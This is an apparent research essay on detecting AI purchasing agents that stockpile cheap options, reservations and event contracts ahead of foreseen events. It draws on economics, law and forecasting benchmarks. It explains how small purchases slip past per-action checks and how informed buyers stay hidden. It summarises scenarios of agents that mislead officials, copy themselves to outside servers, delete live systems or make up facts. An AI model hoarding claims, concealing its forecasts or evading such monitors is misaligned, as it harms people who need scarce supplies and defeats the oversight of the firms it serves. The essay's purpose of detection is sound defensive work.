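# Detecting AI Agents That Accumulate Cheap Contingent Claims Before an Event They Foresee

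## What options, deposits and reservations give their holder

A contingent claim is a right or promise that has value only if some event occurs. Examples include a share option, a table booking, a deposit that holds a price and a bet on an election. Such claims are often cheap because most expire unused, so a buyer who foresees the event can collect many of them for little money. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks such as purchasing with limited supervision, could do the same through purchases too small for anyone to notice. There is no confirmed public case of this, so anyone who wants to catch an agent before the event has to reason mostly from human cases, the best known of which is about 2,500 years old.

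In *Politics*, Aristotle tells the story of Thales of Miletus, a philosopher whose critics said his poverty proved that philosophy was useless. Thales used his knowledge of the stars to predict, while it was still winter, that the next olive crop would be large. He raised a small sum and paid deposits on all the olive presses in Miletus and Chios, at a low rent because nobody bid against him. At harvest, everyone wanted a press at once, so Thales rented out the presses on his own terms and made a great deal of money.

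Finance writers usually treat Thales's deal for the presses as the first recorded option trade. VoxEU, an economics site, describes him as buying a call option on their rental price, which is a right to rent at a price fixed beforehand. Aristotle instead called the scheme a monopoly. He compared it to that of a man in Sicily who bought up all the iron from the mines and made a hundred talents on a capital of fifty. The ruler, Dionysius, then expelled the man from Syracuse.

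The two readings point to different sources of profit. Thales would have earned the gap between the winter rent and the harvest rent even with one press in ten, and holding every press would also have let him set the harvest rent. In *The Early History of Option Contracts*, Poitras argues against Aristotle that Thales might have profited without a monopoly. Poitras also finds it unclear how anyone could forecast an olive crop six months ahead, and what the deposits bought. If they were down payments on a binding contract, a poor harvest would have left Thales owing rent on presses that nobody wanted, whereas with options he would have lost only the deposits.

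### The forms a claim can take

Poitras gives the standard definition of an option as the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a later date on stated terms. The holder pays a premium for this right. On the Antwerp exchange in the sixteenth century, a merchant could agree to buy goods for future delivery and keep the right to withdraw after two or three months for a fee.

A reservation gives its holder a place in the queue for something scarce, such as a hotel room or a delivery slot, and often costs nothing until the holder uses it. A deposit is money paid up front to hold an item or a price. If the buyer can cancel and lose only the deposit, it works like an option premium.

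A precommitment is a promise about what someone will do if the event occurs. A haulier might promise to serve one customer first if a port closes. Early insurance contracts, which paid out on a single event, are also precommitments, and Poitras counts them as options. All these claims depend on the other party keeping its word. In Poitras's example from the Book of Genesis, Jacob worked seven years for the right to marry Rachel, but her father, Laban, then offered him her sister instead.

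An event contract is a simple bet on whether something will happen. Usually, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if a named event happens by a set date and nothing if it does not. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a price of $0.60 suggests a market estimate of a 60% chance. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* points out that the US statute on derivatives does not define "event contract", but exchanges are listing many more of them. The Congressional Research Service counts an average of five new contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025.

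In each of these forms, the buyer pays a holding cost, which includes any premiums, deposits, collateral and other costs of acquiring and keeping the claim. The trigger event is the event that makes the claim valuable.

### Forty generators

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent handle its purchasing. For a non-refundable fee of $200, rental yards in the region sell the right to rent a generator at $1,000 a week at any time in the coming winter. In an ordinary week that right is worth nothing, because anyone can rent at about the same price. In a long power cut a generator rents for $6,000, so each right is worth $5,000 to its holder.

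The break-even probability is the holding cost divided by the payoff, which here is 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4%. If the chance of a power cut is *p*, the expected profit on one right is 5,000*p* − 200 dollars, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 4%. If the yard puts the chance at 2% and a buyer puts it at 10%, the yard values the right at $100 and the buyer values it at $500, so both expect to profit from a sale at $200.

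That 4% is the break-even probability of a power cut at any time during the life of the right. If the yards charged $200 every month, one right would cost $1,000 over a five-month winter, and the break-even probability would rise to 20%. A buyer who knew roughly when the power cut was coming could skip the early months, so knowing the timing is worth money even when everyone agrees that the event will happen eventually.

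The firm needs three generators to keep running. Its agent buys rights to 40, out of 50 in the region.

| | What the firm needs | What the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | 3 | 40 |
| Share of the region's 50 | 6% | 80% |
| Fees paid | $600 | $8,000 |
| Worth in a power cut | $15,000 | $200,000 |

The first three rights are an ordinary hedge, like that of the airline in the Congressional Research Service's account, which fixes the price of its jet fuel in advance. A hedger may sensibly buy even when the chance of a power cut is below 4%, since a stopped production line can cost far more than $5,000. Those three purchases are therefore almost no evidence of what the agent expects. The other 37 are either a bet on a power cut or a mistake.

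The $200,000 estimate is conservative because it assumes a rent of $6,000. With the agent holding rights to four-fifths of the supply, the rent could go higher, and the agent's position would start to resemble a corner, which is control of so much of a supply that those who need it must pay the holder's price. But the agent cannot turn the rights into money quietly. It must either pay $40,000 in rent and hire the machines out again or find buyers for the rights, and it would do either only after the power has gone out.

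### Three ways of being right

If the power cut comes, the agent will appear to have shown remarkable judgement, but its forty purchases would look the same in three different cases. It may have reasoned well from public facts, such as a forecast of ice storms combined with the grid operator's published maintenance notices, and reached a private forecast, which is a probability that differs from both the one implied by market prices and its overseers' estimate. It may have had inside information, meaning non-public facts obtained through a position of access or trust, such as a confidential notice from the utility in the firm's mailbox. Or it may have been able to cause the power cut, perhaps through credentials for the equipment that switches the local supply.

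Control over the event is the most dangerous, because the rights then give their holder a $200,000 incentive to cause a power cut. Dechert reports that US regulators have noticed the same weakness in event contracts, which are especially open to manipulation when one person or a small group controls the outcome. But influence over an event is not wrongful in itself. For example, a company that plans to build a factory may first buy the land around the site.

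Trading on inside information is illegal in many financial markets, though the scope of the rules varies. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) reports that the enforcement division of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, treats insider trading as illegal in all its markets, including prediction markets. But the division will bring cases only against people who tip or trade with misappropriated information, because these markets exist to discover prices and are not based on a general duty to disclose.

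Trading on a private forecast is generally lawful. The preamble to the European Union's market abuse law, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), states that research and estimates based on public data are not in themselves inside information, except for research that the market routinely expects to be published and that helps to form prices. It also excludes conduct that involves no financial instrument and affects only a spot market, so the regulation seems not to cover generator rentals at all.

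Outside financial markets, the older law of contract applies, and it is tolerant of buyers who know more than the seller. In *Laidlaw v. Organ*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1817, the New Orleans merchant Organ had learned that Britain and the United States had made peace. He went straight to a seller who had not heard the news and bought 111 hogsheads of tobacco. The seller asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. The price rose by 30 to 50% when the news spread. Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share what he knew, because such a duty would be hard to limit where both sides could get the same information. But neither party may say or do anything to deceive the other, and the court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so.

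Organ had learned a fact early. On Marshall's reasoning, a buyer who has only thought harder about public facts is in at least as strong a position. Organ's counsel argued that two parties can never be exactly equal in what they know or in what they infer from it, and that a rule requiring such equality would be romantic. Moralists have been less comfortable with these advantages. The French jurist Pothier, quoted at length in the report of the case, had difficulty excusing a merchant who sells corn at a famine price while knowing that a fleet of corn ships is about to arrive.

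Whether the agent was entitled to act also depends on the authority its firm gave it, which is separate from the question of the sellers' rights. A human purchasing manager who spent $7,400 of the firm's money on 37 surplus rights because of a hunch about the grid would probably break no market rule, but could still expect the firm to challenge the purchase. The firm is therefore the party with a reason to monitor the agent.

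### Profit without public benefit

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a good forecaster can profit without doing any good. He distinguished discovery, which uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is early possession of a fact that everyone will learn in time, such as next year's weather. Knowing about the power cut in advance is foreknowledge, because people will find out that it has happened without the agent's help.

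Hirshleifer's example has one good, corn, and a future with two possible states. Everyone starts with 100 units of corn now, plus a claim to 200 units if state *a* occurs and 80 if state *b* occurs. Everyone believes that state *a* has a 60% chance and state *b* a 40% chance. With the preferences Hirshleifer assumes, a claim to one unit of corn trades for 0.3 units of present corn if it pays out in state *a*, and 0.5 if it pays out in state *b*.

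Now suppose one person learns for certain that *a* will occur. That person sells their 80 *b*-claims, which will be worthless, for 40 units of present corn and spends it on 133 more *a*-claims, ending with 333 units while everyone else has about 200. A bolder speculator would put everything into *a*-claims, let the news out and sell some after the price had risen from 0.3 to 0.5.

Suppose instead that everyone learns the same fact before any trading. The price of *a*-claims rises to 0.5 and the price of *b*-claims falls to zero, but nobody trades, because everyone now wants *a*-claims and nobody will sell them. Each person ends with the 200 units he would have had anyway, so the community should pay nothing for the information. The private gain in the first case came entirely from other people's holdings.

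Production changes the result only if the news spreads. Hirshleifer lets each person give up one unit of corn now for either 2.5 more units in state *a* or 2.5 more in state *b*. At the old prices the second choice is worth more, so everyone takes it. Even the person who secretly knows that *a* is coming takes it, then sells the *b* claims to someone else before they become worthless. The secret therefore changes only who owns what, whereas public news would lead everyone to invest for state *a* and have more corn when it arrives.

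The generator case works the same way. If the agent told the grid operator or the rental yards what it expected, they could bring in generators from other regions. If it quietly buys 40 rights instead, the region still has 50 generators on the night of the power cut, and the agent's firm has a claim on most of them. A sharp rise in the $200 fee would give other buyers some warning, but they get none if the purchases are too small to change the fee.

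Hirshleifer assumed perfect markets, but he noted two limits on real speculators. A lone speculator's "puny wealth endowment" restricts how much he can buy, and most contingencies have no market. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, could have bet on its effect on land and cotton prices, but so many other things moved those prices that the bet would have been a gamble. Cheap contingent claims ease the first limit, since $8,000 is enough to hold rights worth $200,000 in a power cut. The spread of event contracts eases the second by creating markets for more contingencies.

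Economists have not settled how much good informed trading does. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that policy proposals range from subsidising the gathering of information to taxing trades based on it, and that the welfare effects remain largely unexplored. The CFTC leans towards seeing informed trading as beneficial. Under the rule it proposed in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, it would count useful information as a public benefit of event contracts, and would count against them a particular risk of insiders exploiting non-public information. The case for informed trading is strongest where trades move a visible price, so it has little force where a buyer takes care not to move one.

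### Checks on single purchases and checks on the total

The firm in the example requires approval for any purchase above $500. This is a per-action check, which applies to a single purchase or order at a time. Each $200 fee passes, and would still pass if the agent bought 400 claims instead of forty. A $150 limit would stop all forty, but it would also stop a large part of the firm's ordinary orders.

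An aggregate check sums holdings across purchases, accounts, sellers and time, and its usefulness depends largely on which quantity it sums. The fees total $8,000, which a firm of moderate size might spend on a few laptops, and a quarterly cap of $10,000 would allow the whole position. The ledger shows forty expenses of $200, and would show none if the agent had used free reservations. A monitor with only these figures would find nothing unusual, because they are ordinary costs. Counting the generators reveals the problem, because the agent needs three and holds claims on 40 of the 50. To get that count, someone has to recognise that a "standby hold" from one yard and a "priority booking" from another are claims on the same event, and then estimate what they would all be worth if it happened.

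Financial markets have long had controls of this kind. US derivatives exchanges must meet requirements on position limits and market surveillance, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets*. The CFTC withdrew one such control on July 17, 2026, when it ended the routine reports on large positions in physical commodity swaps that clearing organisations, their members and swap dealers had been filing, as Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* reports. But the generator rights never pass through an exchange. Each rental yard knows only its own sales, and the firm that employs the agent may be the only party with all forty entries in one ledger.

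## Why an AI system might accumulate claims, and how good its forecasts are

The firm's ledger would list the forty purchases but not the reasons for them. The agent might be trying to make money for the firm, insuring its task far more heavily than necessary, or gathering resources for its own aims. An agent trading for the firm has reason to hide its purchases from the rental yards. An agent with its own aims also has reason to hide them from the firm. An agent that is over-insuring its task may not hide them from anyone.

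### Profit for the owner

Thales bought his rights for himself, and a firm that gives its agent a budget and tells it to make money may likewise want the agent to buy rights to 40 generators. A monitor who works for the firm would then have little reason to object, and the harm would fall on other people who need a generator.

Worse, an AI system might help cause the event it profits from, in which case it could do so without a forecast. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned that autonomous trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. It added that models might start to collude or manipulate markets without their human manager intending it or knowing.

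The committee, writing in April 2025, gave no example of a model doing so. In the survey it cited, financial firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous, though 55% involved some autonomous decision-making. The committee called autonomous trading strategies a future possibility, held back by scarce data and unpredictable behaviour. By July 2026, AI systems could bet on hundreds of prediction markets every week, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

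### Too much insurance

An agent whose job is to keep the production line running has a good reason to hold more than three rights, because a yard may fail to deliver. Suppose each yard independently delivers 90% of the time. With three rights, the firm gets all three generators only 73% of the time. With six, it gets at least three 99.9% of the time, and a sensible buyer would stop around there. But if the firm judges the agent only on downtime and charges the fees to another budget, the agent has no reason to stop, because each additional right still slightly reduces the risk of downtime.

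*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a report for Arcadia Impact, describes a similar pattern called institutional compromise. It is one of the report's two threat models, which are accounts of how harm might come about. In this one, an institution gives an AI agent legitimate access to something important, such as an energy grid or the allocation of hospital resources, and the agent pursues its target further than anyone intended.

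In their scenario, a defence ministry lets an agent run its military supply chains. The agent optimises for efficiency, reroutes supplies based on its own threat assessment and makes purchases that differ from what commanders want. When officials question it, it gives explanations that satisfy them but obscure how much it is deciding alone. Six months later, forward positions are short of supplies, and nobody finds out until fighting starts.

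The scenario is invented, and the agent in it leaves some units with too little instead of hoarding claims. But as with hoarding, every decision is authorised and the damage appears only when the event arrives. Bollinger and colleagues argue that today's AI systems already have the capabilities needed for institutional compromise. They cite a small real example from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine bug to fix. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

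### Resources for the agent's own aims

The other threat model is a power-seeking agent that escapes its developer's control and accumulates computing power, money, energy and labour. In Bollinger and colleagues' scenario, an agent inside an AI company recognises that it may be modified or shut down after a coming evaluation. It submits plausible requests for more computing power, copies itself to outside servers and later pays for the servers with bounties it earns by reporting software bugs.

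Contingent claims would suit an agent with only a few thousand dollars, because that amount will not buy a data centre but might reserve capacity in several. Formal work on power-seeking examines whether most goals would give an AI system a reason to seek resources at all.

Bollinger and colleagues judged in June 2026 that AI systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this threat model requires, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly. Their evidence includes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000 and, without prompting, cut its running costs by a factor of ten. Separately, it made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until they read the logs afterwards. These abilities would help a power-seeking agent, although this agent was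 only carrying out its assigned task.

An ordinary purchasing agent could also move from one threat model to the other. Bollinger and colleagues describe an authorised system that begins to acquire outside resources, including financial instruments, without permission, and argue that monitoring should be designed to catch this. Accumulating cheap claims could be an early form of such behaviour.

### When surplus claims become dangerous

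In an ordinary winter, the forty rights would expire and the firm would lose $8,000. The outcome would be catastrophic only if an agent held claims on something that people cannot do without for long, such as electricity, computing power for essential services, transport or medicine, and kept it from them in a crisis. The agent could do this unintentionally. If it holds 37 idle generators on the night of the power cut and nobody at the firm knows, a nearby care home may go without one.

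Several things would have to go wrong together, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Agents with authority to buy things are already feasible, and the Amazon outage shows that an agent can do far more than its task requires, though no confirmed case involves contingent claims. The agent would also have to hold claims on a large share of the supply. That is cheap for generators in one region, but buying up a country's supply of a medicine would take far more money and would probably involve contracts that people negotiate and sign.

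Sellers would then have to honour the claims during the crisis, and the authorities would have to let them. A government with emergency powers may be able to requisition generators or medicines regardless of existing contracts, so the claims would probably do most damage in the first hours, or in a local crisis too small for such powers. The most extreme outcome, in which an agent uses scarce supplies to bargain for lasting control, is speculative. Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory because nobody has confirmed a real incident to test them against.

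### How AI forecasters compare with people

An agent can do harm without forecasting anything if it over-insures or causes the event itself. But to profit from foresight, it must estimate the event's probability more accurately than the people who sell it the claims.

The best-known test of this skill is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Half of its questions come from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

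In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

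These figures are not enough to show that the two differ, or that they are equal. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it acknowledges that the statistical extrapolation from them grows less reliable over time. It promised a new round for autumn 2026, but no result had appeared by early December.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a more recent contest at the forecasting website Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), whereas the professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

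Trading profits are more striking but harder to interpret. One founder told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for event contracts. Another said that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them, but thought that much of the advantage came from speed and diligence. A person may need hours to find a mispriced market, and can then trade only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can work through hundreds of markets. The first founder did not expect to repeat his return, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

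Founders with large profits are also more likely to talk about them than founders with losses. On one leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into bets, every agent lost money, even though several forecast more accurately than the market, according to Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*

### The dispute over copied prices

A forecaster can look skilled by repeating the market price. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, made this a central complaint in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the institute. It cited the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It also cited a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanation of one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based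 trackers".

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much ForecastBench's entrants improved on the prices they saw. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some forecasters would beat the price by luck. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The best forecasters may well have a small edge over the price, but the great majority have none.

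Much of the apparent skill of weaker systems comes from seeing the market price. On ForecastBench's index for market questions, a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the prices. But a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster's estimate will often be close to a good market's price.

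An agent whose forecast equals the market price has no private forecast. If the market price implies a 2% chance of an event and the agent agrees, a claim that costs 2% of its payoff offers no expected profit, and trading fees would make the expected result a small loss.

The market is particularly hard to beat on cheap claims, because a low price usually means traders agree the event is unlikely. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, seven of ten models beat the market on questions priced near 50%, but all ten did worse than the market on questions where the price implied near certainty. Dominus found a similar pattern across 423,396 forecasts. An agent that accumulates cheap claims in a busy market is therefore betting where the evidence for AI skill is weakest.

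### Events that nobody prices

If rental yards set the $200 fee by habit, an agent only has to forecast better than the yards' rough guess, not better than the thousands of traders in a busy market.

In *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), the investment firm Bridgewater tested how accurately its AI system forecasts events. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system scored 0.085 when it could search the news but could not see market prices. The market price alone scored 0.096.

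On a harder set of 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the price was more accurate than the AI's forecasts, scoring 0.111 against 0.126 (lower is better). But a weighted average that gave the AI's forecasts about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone, so they must have contained some information that the price lacked. An agent could therefore sometimes have a useful private forecast even if its forecasts are less accurate than the market's on average.

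Some of that information may come from public documents that few people read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes an agent from Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and changed his mind partly because an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. A similar agent could read every maintenance notice that a grid operator publishes.

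Confidential data could matter even more. A purchasing agent may see the firm's email, its equipment logs and its suppliers' warnings about delays, none of which appear in ForecastBench's public questions. A mediocre forecaster who has seen the utility's confidential notice will beat a superforecaster who has not. A poor score on a public leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that an agent will forecast poorly inside a firm.

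### Comparing what an agent states with what it buys

A firm could check for a hidden forecast by asking its agent how likely a long power cut is this winter and comparing the answer with the agent's purchases. The break-even probability for a generator right is 4%, so an agent that buys surplus rights for their expected value must put the chance at 4% or more. If it says 1%, the firm should investigate the discrepancy. Bollinger and colleagues recommend a broader version of this check, which compares what a system tells its operators with what its actions reveal. No published experiment has yet applied it to contingent claims.

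The implied figure depends on what the agent thinks a claim is worth. If it counts a stopped production line as a loss of $50,000 and believes that one more right would prevent it, the break-even probability falls to 0.4%, so even the agent that said 1% is consistent. Free reservations are a bigger problem because their break-even probability is zero. An observer can infer almost nothing from them about the agent's forecast unless holding them uses up something scarce or cancelling them carries a penalty.

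A firm can learn more from the size of a bet if it knows how the agent chooses that size. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, a trader who gives an event probability *p* spends a share *f* = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*) of the budget on a contract that costs *q* and pays $1. Solving for *p* gives *p* = *q* + *f*(1 − *q*). An agent that puts 20% of its budget into contracts at $0.10 is acting as if the chance were 28%. If it bets more cautiously, at half the Kelly amount, the same purchase implies a chance of 46%.

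Later profits would not show which figure was right. Gu and colleagues give an example in which the market price implies a 50% chance of an event, a forecaster says 90%, and the true chance is 60%. The forecaster is less accurate than the market but still makes money on average by buying, because the event is more likely than the price implies.

Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge their stated probabilities towards 50%, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. Their correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which turns a stated 10% into roughly 2%. Hedging raises the stated probability of an unlikely event, so it cannot explain why an agent says 1% but buys as if the chance were above 4%. It could explain a similar gap for an event with a chance above 50%, because there it lowers the stated figure. Answers also vary from one run to the next,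 so the firm should ask several times and average the answers.

Reading the agent's reasoning may not resolve a conflict, because an explanation can be convincing without describing what caused the purchase. The agent could call each booking a precaution, as the agent in the defence scenario might. Real AI systems sometimes mislead people. Bollinger and colleagues cite a project that searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of AI conversations from October 2025 to March 2026. The project found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while avoiding oversight. Bollinger and colleagues caution that these incidents are not evidence of AI systems operating autonomously in the wild.

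A dishonest agent could also exploit a gap in this comparison. A purchase shows only that the agent's forecast is above the break-even probability, so an agent that is certain of a power cut could report 10%, buy all forty rights and appear consistent. The firm could narrow the gap by putting the same question to a second copy of the model that has access only to public information. If that copy's estimate is 2% and the purchasing agent's is 10%, the firm should check what the purchasing agent has read.

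## What theory says about spotting an informed buyer

A firm can ask its own agent how likely a power cut is, but a rental yard, an exchange or a regulator usually sees only the orders. Economists' standard model of what orders reveal comes from *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), which shows how a trader with private knowledge can buy heavily and still hide among people who trade for unrelated reasons.

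### An order hidden among others

The model has one share and three kinds of trader. The insider knows what the share will turn out to be worth, *v*. Everyone else knows only that *v* follows a normal distribution with mean *p*₀ and variance Σ₀. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to *v*, and their combined order *u* has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of each trade, see only the total *y* = *x* + *u*, where *x* is the insider's order. They compete until they make no profit on average, so the price equals their best estimate of *v* given *y*.

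Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share in the total order, so that *p* = *p*₀ + λ*y*. The noise orders average zero, so the insider expects a profit of (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*. This is largest when *x* = β(*v* − *p*₀), where β = 1 ÷ (2λ). Buying more would lower the expected profit, because each extra share raises the price of all the others in the order.

The market makers know that the insider follows this rule, so their best estimate of *v* rises with *y* at the rate λ = βΣ₀ ÷ (β²Σ₀ + σ²), which is the covariance of *v* and *y* divided by the variance of *y*. Replacing λ with 1 ÷ (2β) and rearranging gives β²Σ₀ = σ². The left side is the variance of the insider's order and the right side is the variance of the noise traders' combined net order, so the insider's order is typically as large as theirs.

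The price then reflects half of the insider's information. Before trading, the market makers' uncertainty about *v* is Σ₀. Seeing the total order reduces it by (βΣ₀)² ÷ (β²Σ₀ + σ²), which equals Σ₀ ÷ 2 because β²Σ₀ = σ².

Suppose a share has an expected value of $100 with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then β is 100 shares per dollar and λ is half a cent per share. An insider who knows the share is worth $110 buys 1,000 shares, pays $105 on average and makes $5,000. If the noise doubles, the insider buys 2,000 shares at the same average price and makes $10,000.

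The size of an order is a poor guide to the quality of the information behind it. If the standard deviation of the share's value were $5 instead of $10, an insider who knew it was worth $105 would still buy 1,000 shares. The same algebra applies to a forecaster who has only an estimate of *v*, as long as the market makers know how accurate such estimates tend to be.

Kyle also lets the insider trade repeatedly. As the rounds get closer together, the insider's expected profit approaches twice the one-round figure and the price converges on *v* by the end of trading. The insider's trades in each round are small compared with the noise trades, but they are positively correlated across rounds, while noise trades are not. The market makers cannot exploit this because they have already adjusted the price for everything they have seen, and to them the next total is as likely to be a net purchase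 as a net sale. Someone who can separate one trader's orders from the rest can see the correlation.

### What changes when someone can see the accounts

A regulator can look up who placed each order, so the insider in the basic model would be easy to spot. Suppose 10,000 noise traders each place an independent order of typical size *s*. Most of their buying and selling cancels out, leaving a net order of about 100*s*, since 100 is the square root of 10,000. The insider's order is about as large as that net order, which makes it about 100 times the size of a typical noise trader's.

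Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Wealth or Stealth?*, add this risk to the model. Their asset is worth either 1 or 0, like an event contract, and the chance of prosecution rises with the size of the insider's order. The insider then trades more than a typical noise trader but less than all the noise traders combined. They cite a study of US insider-trading cases from the 1980s, in which the insider's trades made up a median of about 11% of the day's volume. Those insiders had attracted the regulator's attention, so more careful ones may have traded less.

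On this reasoning, an agent that expects someone to count its generator rights will buy fewer than forty, or spread them across accounts. A monitor could therefore limit the damage without catching anyone, but it would also push accumulators towards positions that are harder to find.

*Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) models a regulator who watches throughout the trading period, with faster trading making prosecution more likely. In this model, heavier penalties do not make up for a less diligent regulator. Near the end of the period, the insider may trade more and more aggressively, because little time remains for anyone to intervene. For an agent that knows when a power cut is coming, the equivalent would be a burst of buying in the last few days. A firm that reviews purchases after the event could weaken this incentive, but by then the agent would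 already control the generators.

### When the price does not move

The model's central assumption is that buying raises the price, which isn't true of the generator rights. The yards charge $200 whether they have sold two rights or forty, so λ is zero and the formula (*v* − *p*₀) ÷ 2λ has no finite answer. A buyer who gains from one right at that price would also gain from the next. Keller and Tseng (2026), in *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game*, prove a general version of this for a market in many contingent claims. If an informed trader could profit from a set of claims without affecting any price, they would do best to buy without limit, so the market could not be in equilibrium.

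Competitive market makers would adjust their prices until the opportunity disappeared, but rental yards that set fees by habit may leave it open all winter. The agent would then keep buying rights until it ran out of generators or money, became unwilling to risk more attention, or found that further rights had lost their value, for example because nobody would rent a fortieth generator.

In Kyle's market, everyone can see the price rise, although nobody can tell whose order caused it. With the generators, the fee is fixed, so the only evidence of informed buying is in the quantities, which sellers rarely publish.

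The market maker in Keller and Tseng's model has another advantage over a rental yard because it sees the orders for every claim at once. If two claims pay in the same circumstances, heavy buying of one can raise the price of both. A dealer in the same position would notice unusual demand for generators, fuel deliveries and hotel rooms outside the region, and raise the price of all three. A yard that rents only generators can't make the connection because it doesn't see the other orders.

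The noise also differs from that in Kyle's model, where noise traders are as likely to sell as to buy and their orders are unrelated to the share's value. People who reserve generators are nearly all buyers, and a public storm forecast may lead hundreds of them to book on the same morning. Bookings can therefore surge even when none of the buyers has private information.

### Choosing between options and shares

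A monitor must anticipate whether an informed trader will buy options or shares. Suppose a share will be worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability, and a call option gives the right to buy it for $100. The option will be worth either nothing or $10, so its fair price is $5. A trader who knows the share will rise makes $10 on one share bought at $100, but only $5 on one option. With $1,000 to spend, the trader can make $100 on ten shares or $1,000 on 200 options.

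In a simplified case of the model in *Informed Option Trading Strategies* (de Jong, 2001), an insider who takes the largest profit on each trade tends to trade shares, while one with limited funds tends to trade options. An insider who wants to stay hidden copies uninformed traders' mix of shares and options, so a monitor who looks only for an unusual preference for options would miss that insider.

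Easley, O'Hara and Srinivas (1998), in *Option Volume and Stock Prices*, modeled when informed traders would use options. In their model, a trader can buy or sell the share, a call option or a put option (a right to sell). Informed traders sometimes use only shares and sometimes use both shares and options. According to Pan and Poteshman (2004), in *The Information of Option Volume for Future Stock Prices*, informed traders use both when options offer high leverage (a large exposure for each dollar spent), when the share is hard to trade in quantity, or when a large fraction of traders are informed.

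By this logic, cheap claims on a power cut should attract informed buyers. The generator rights offer high leverage, and the main alternative is to buy the generators themselves. In the model, however, market makers watch both markets and adjust their prices, so it supports this conclusion only by analogy.

Easley and colleagues tested their model on the 50 firms with the most active options on the Chicago Board Options Exchange in October and November 1990. Baker (1998) explains in *Option Volume and Stock Prices*, a summary of the study, that option volume carried little or no information until the researchers sorted trades by direction. They grouped purchases of calls with sales of puts, since both profit when the share rises, and put the opposite trades in a second group. Each group then helped predict share prices.

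Pan and Poteshman point out that, contrary to the theory, four of the six estimated effects of earlier "good news" trades on later share prices were negative. Easley and colleagues themselves called this result puzzling. Their study is better evidence that sorting claims by what makes them pay out reveals information than that a monitor can tell what the buyer expects.

Sorting also leaves hedgers mixed in with speculators. Michael, Cucuringu and Howison (2022), in *Option Volume Imbalance as a Predictor for Equity Market Returns*, use the same two groups and acknowledge that they cannot identify customers who buy options to hedge. A monitor has similar trouble recognizing the firm's first three generators as a hedge unless it knows how many the firm needs.

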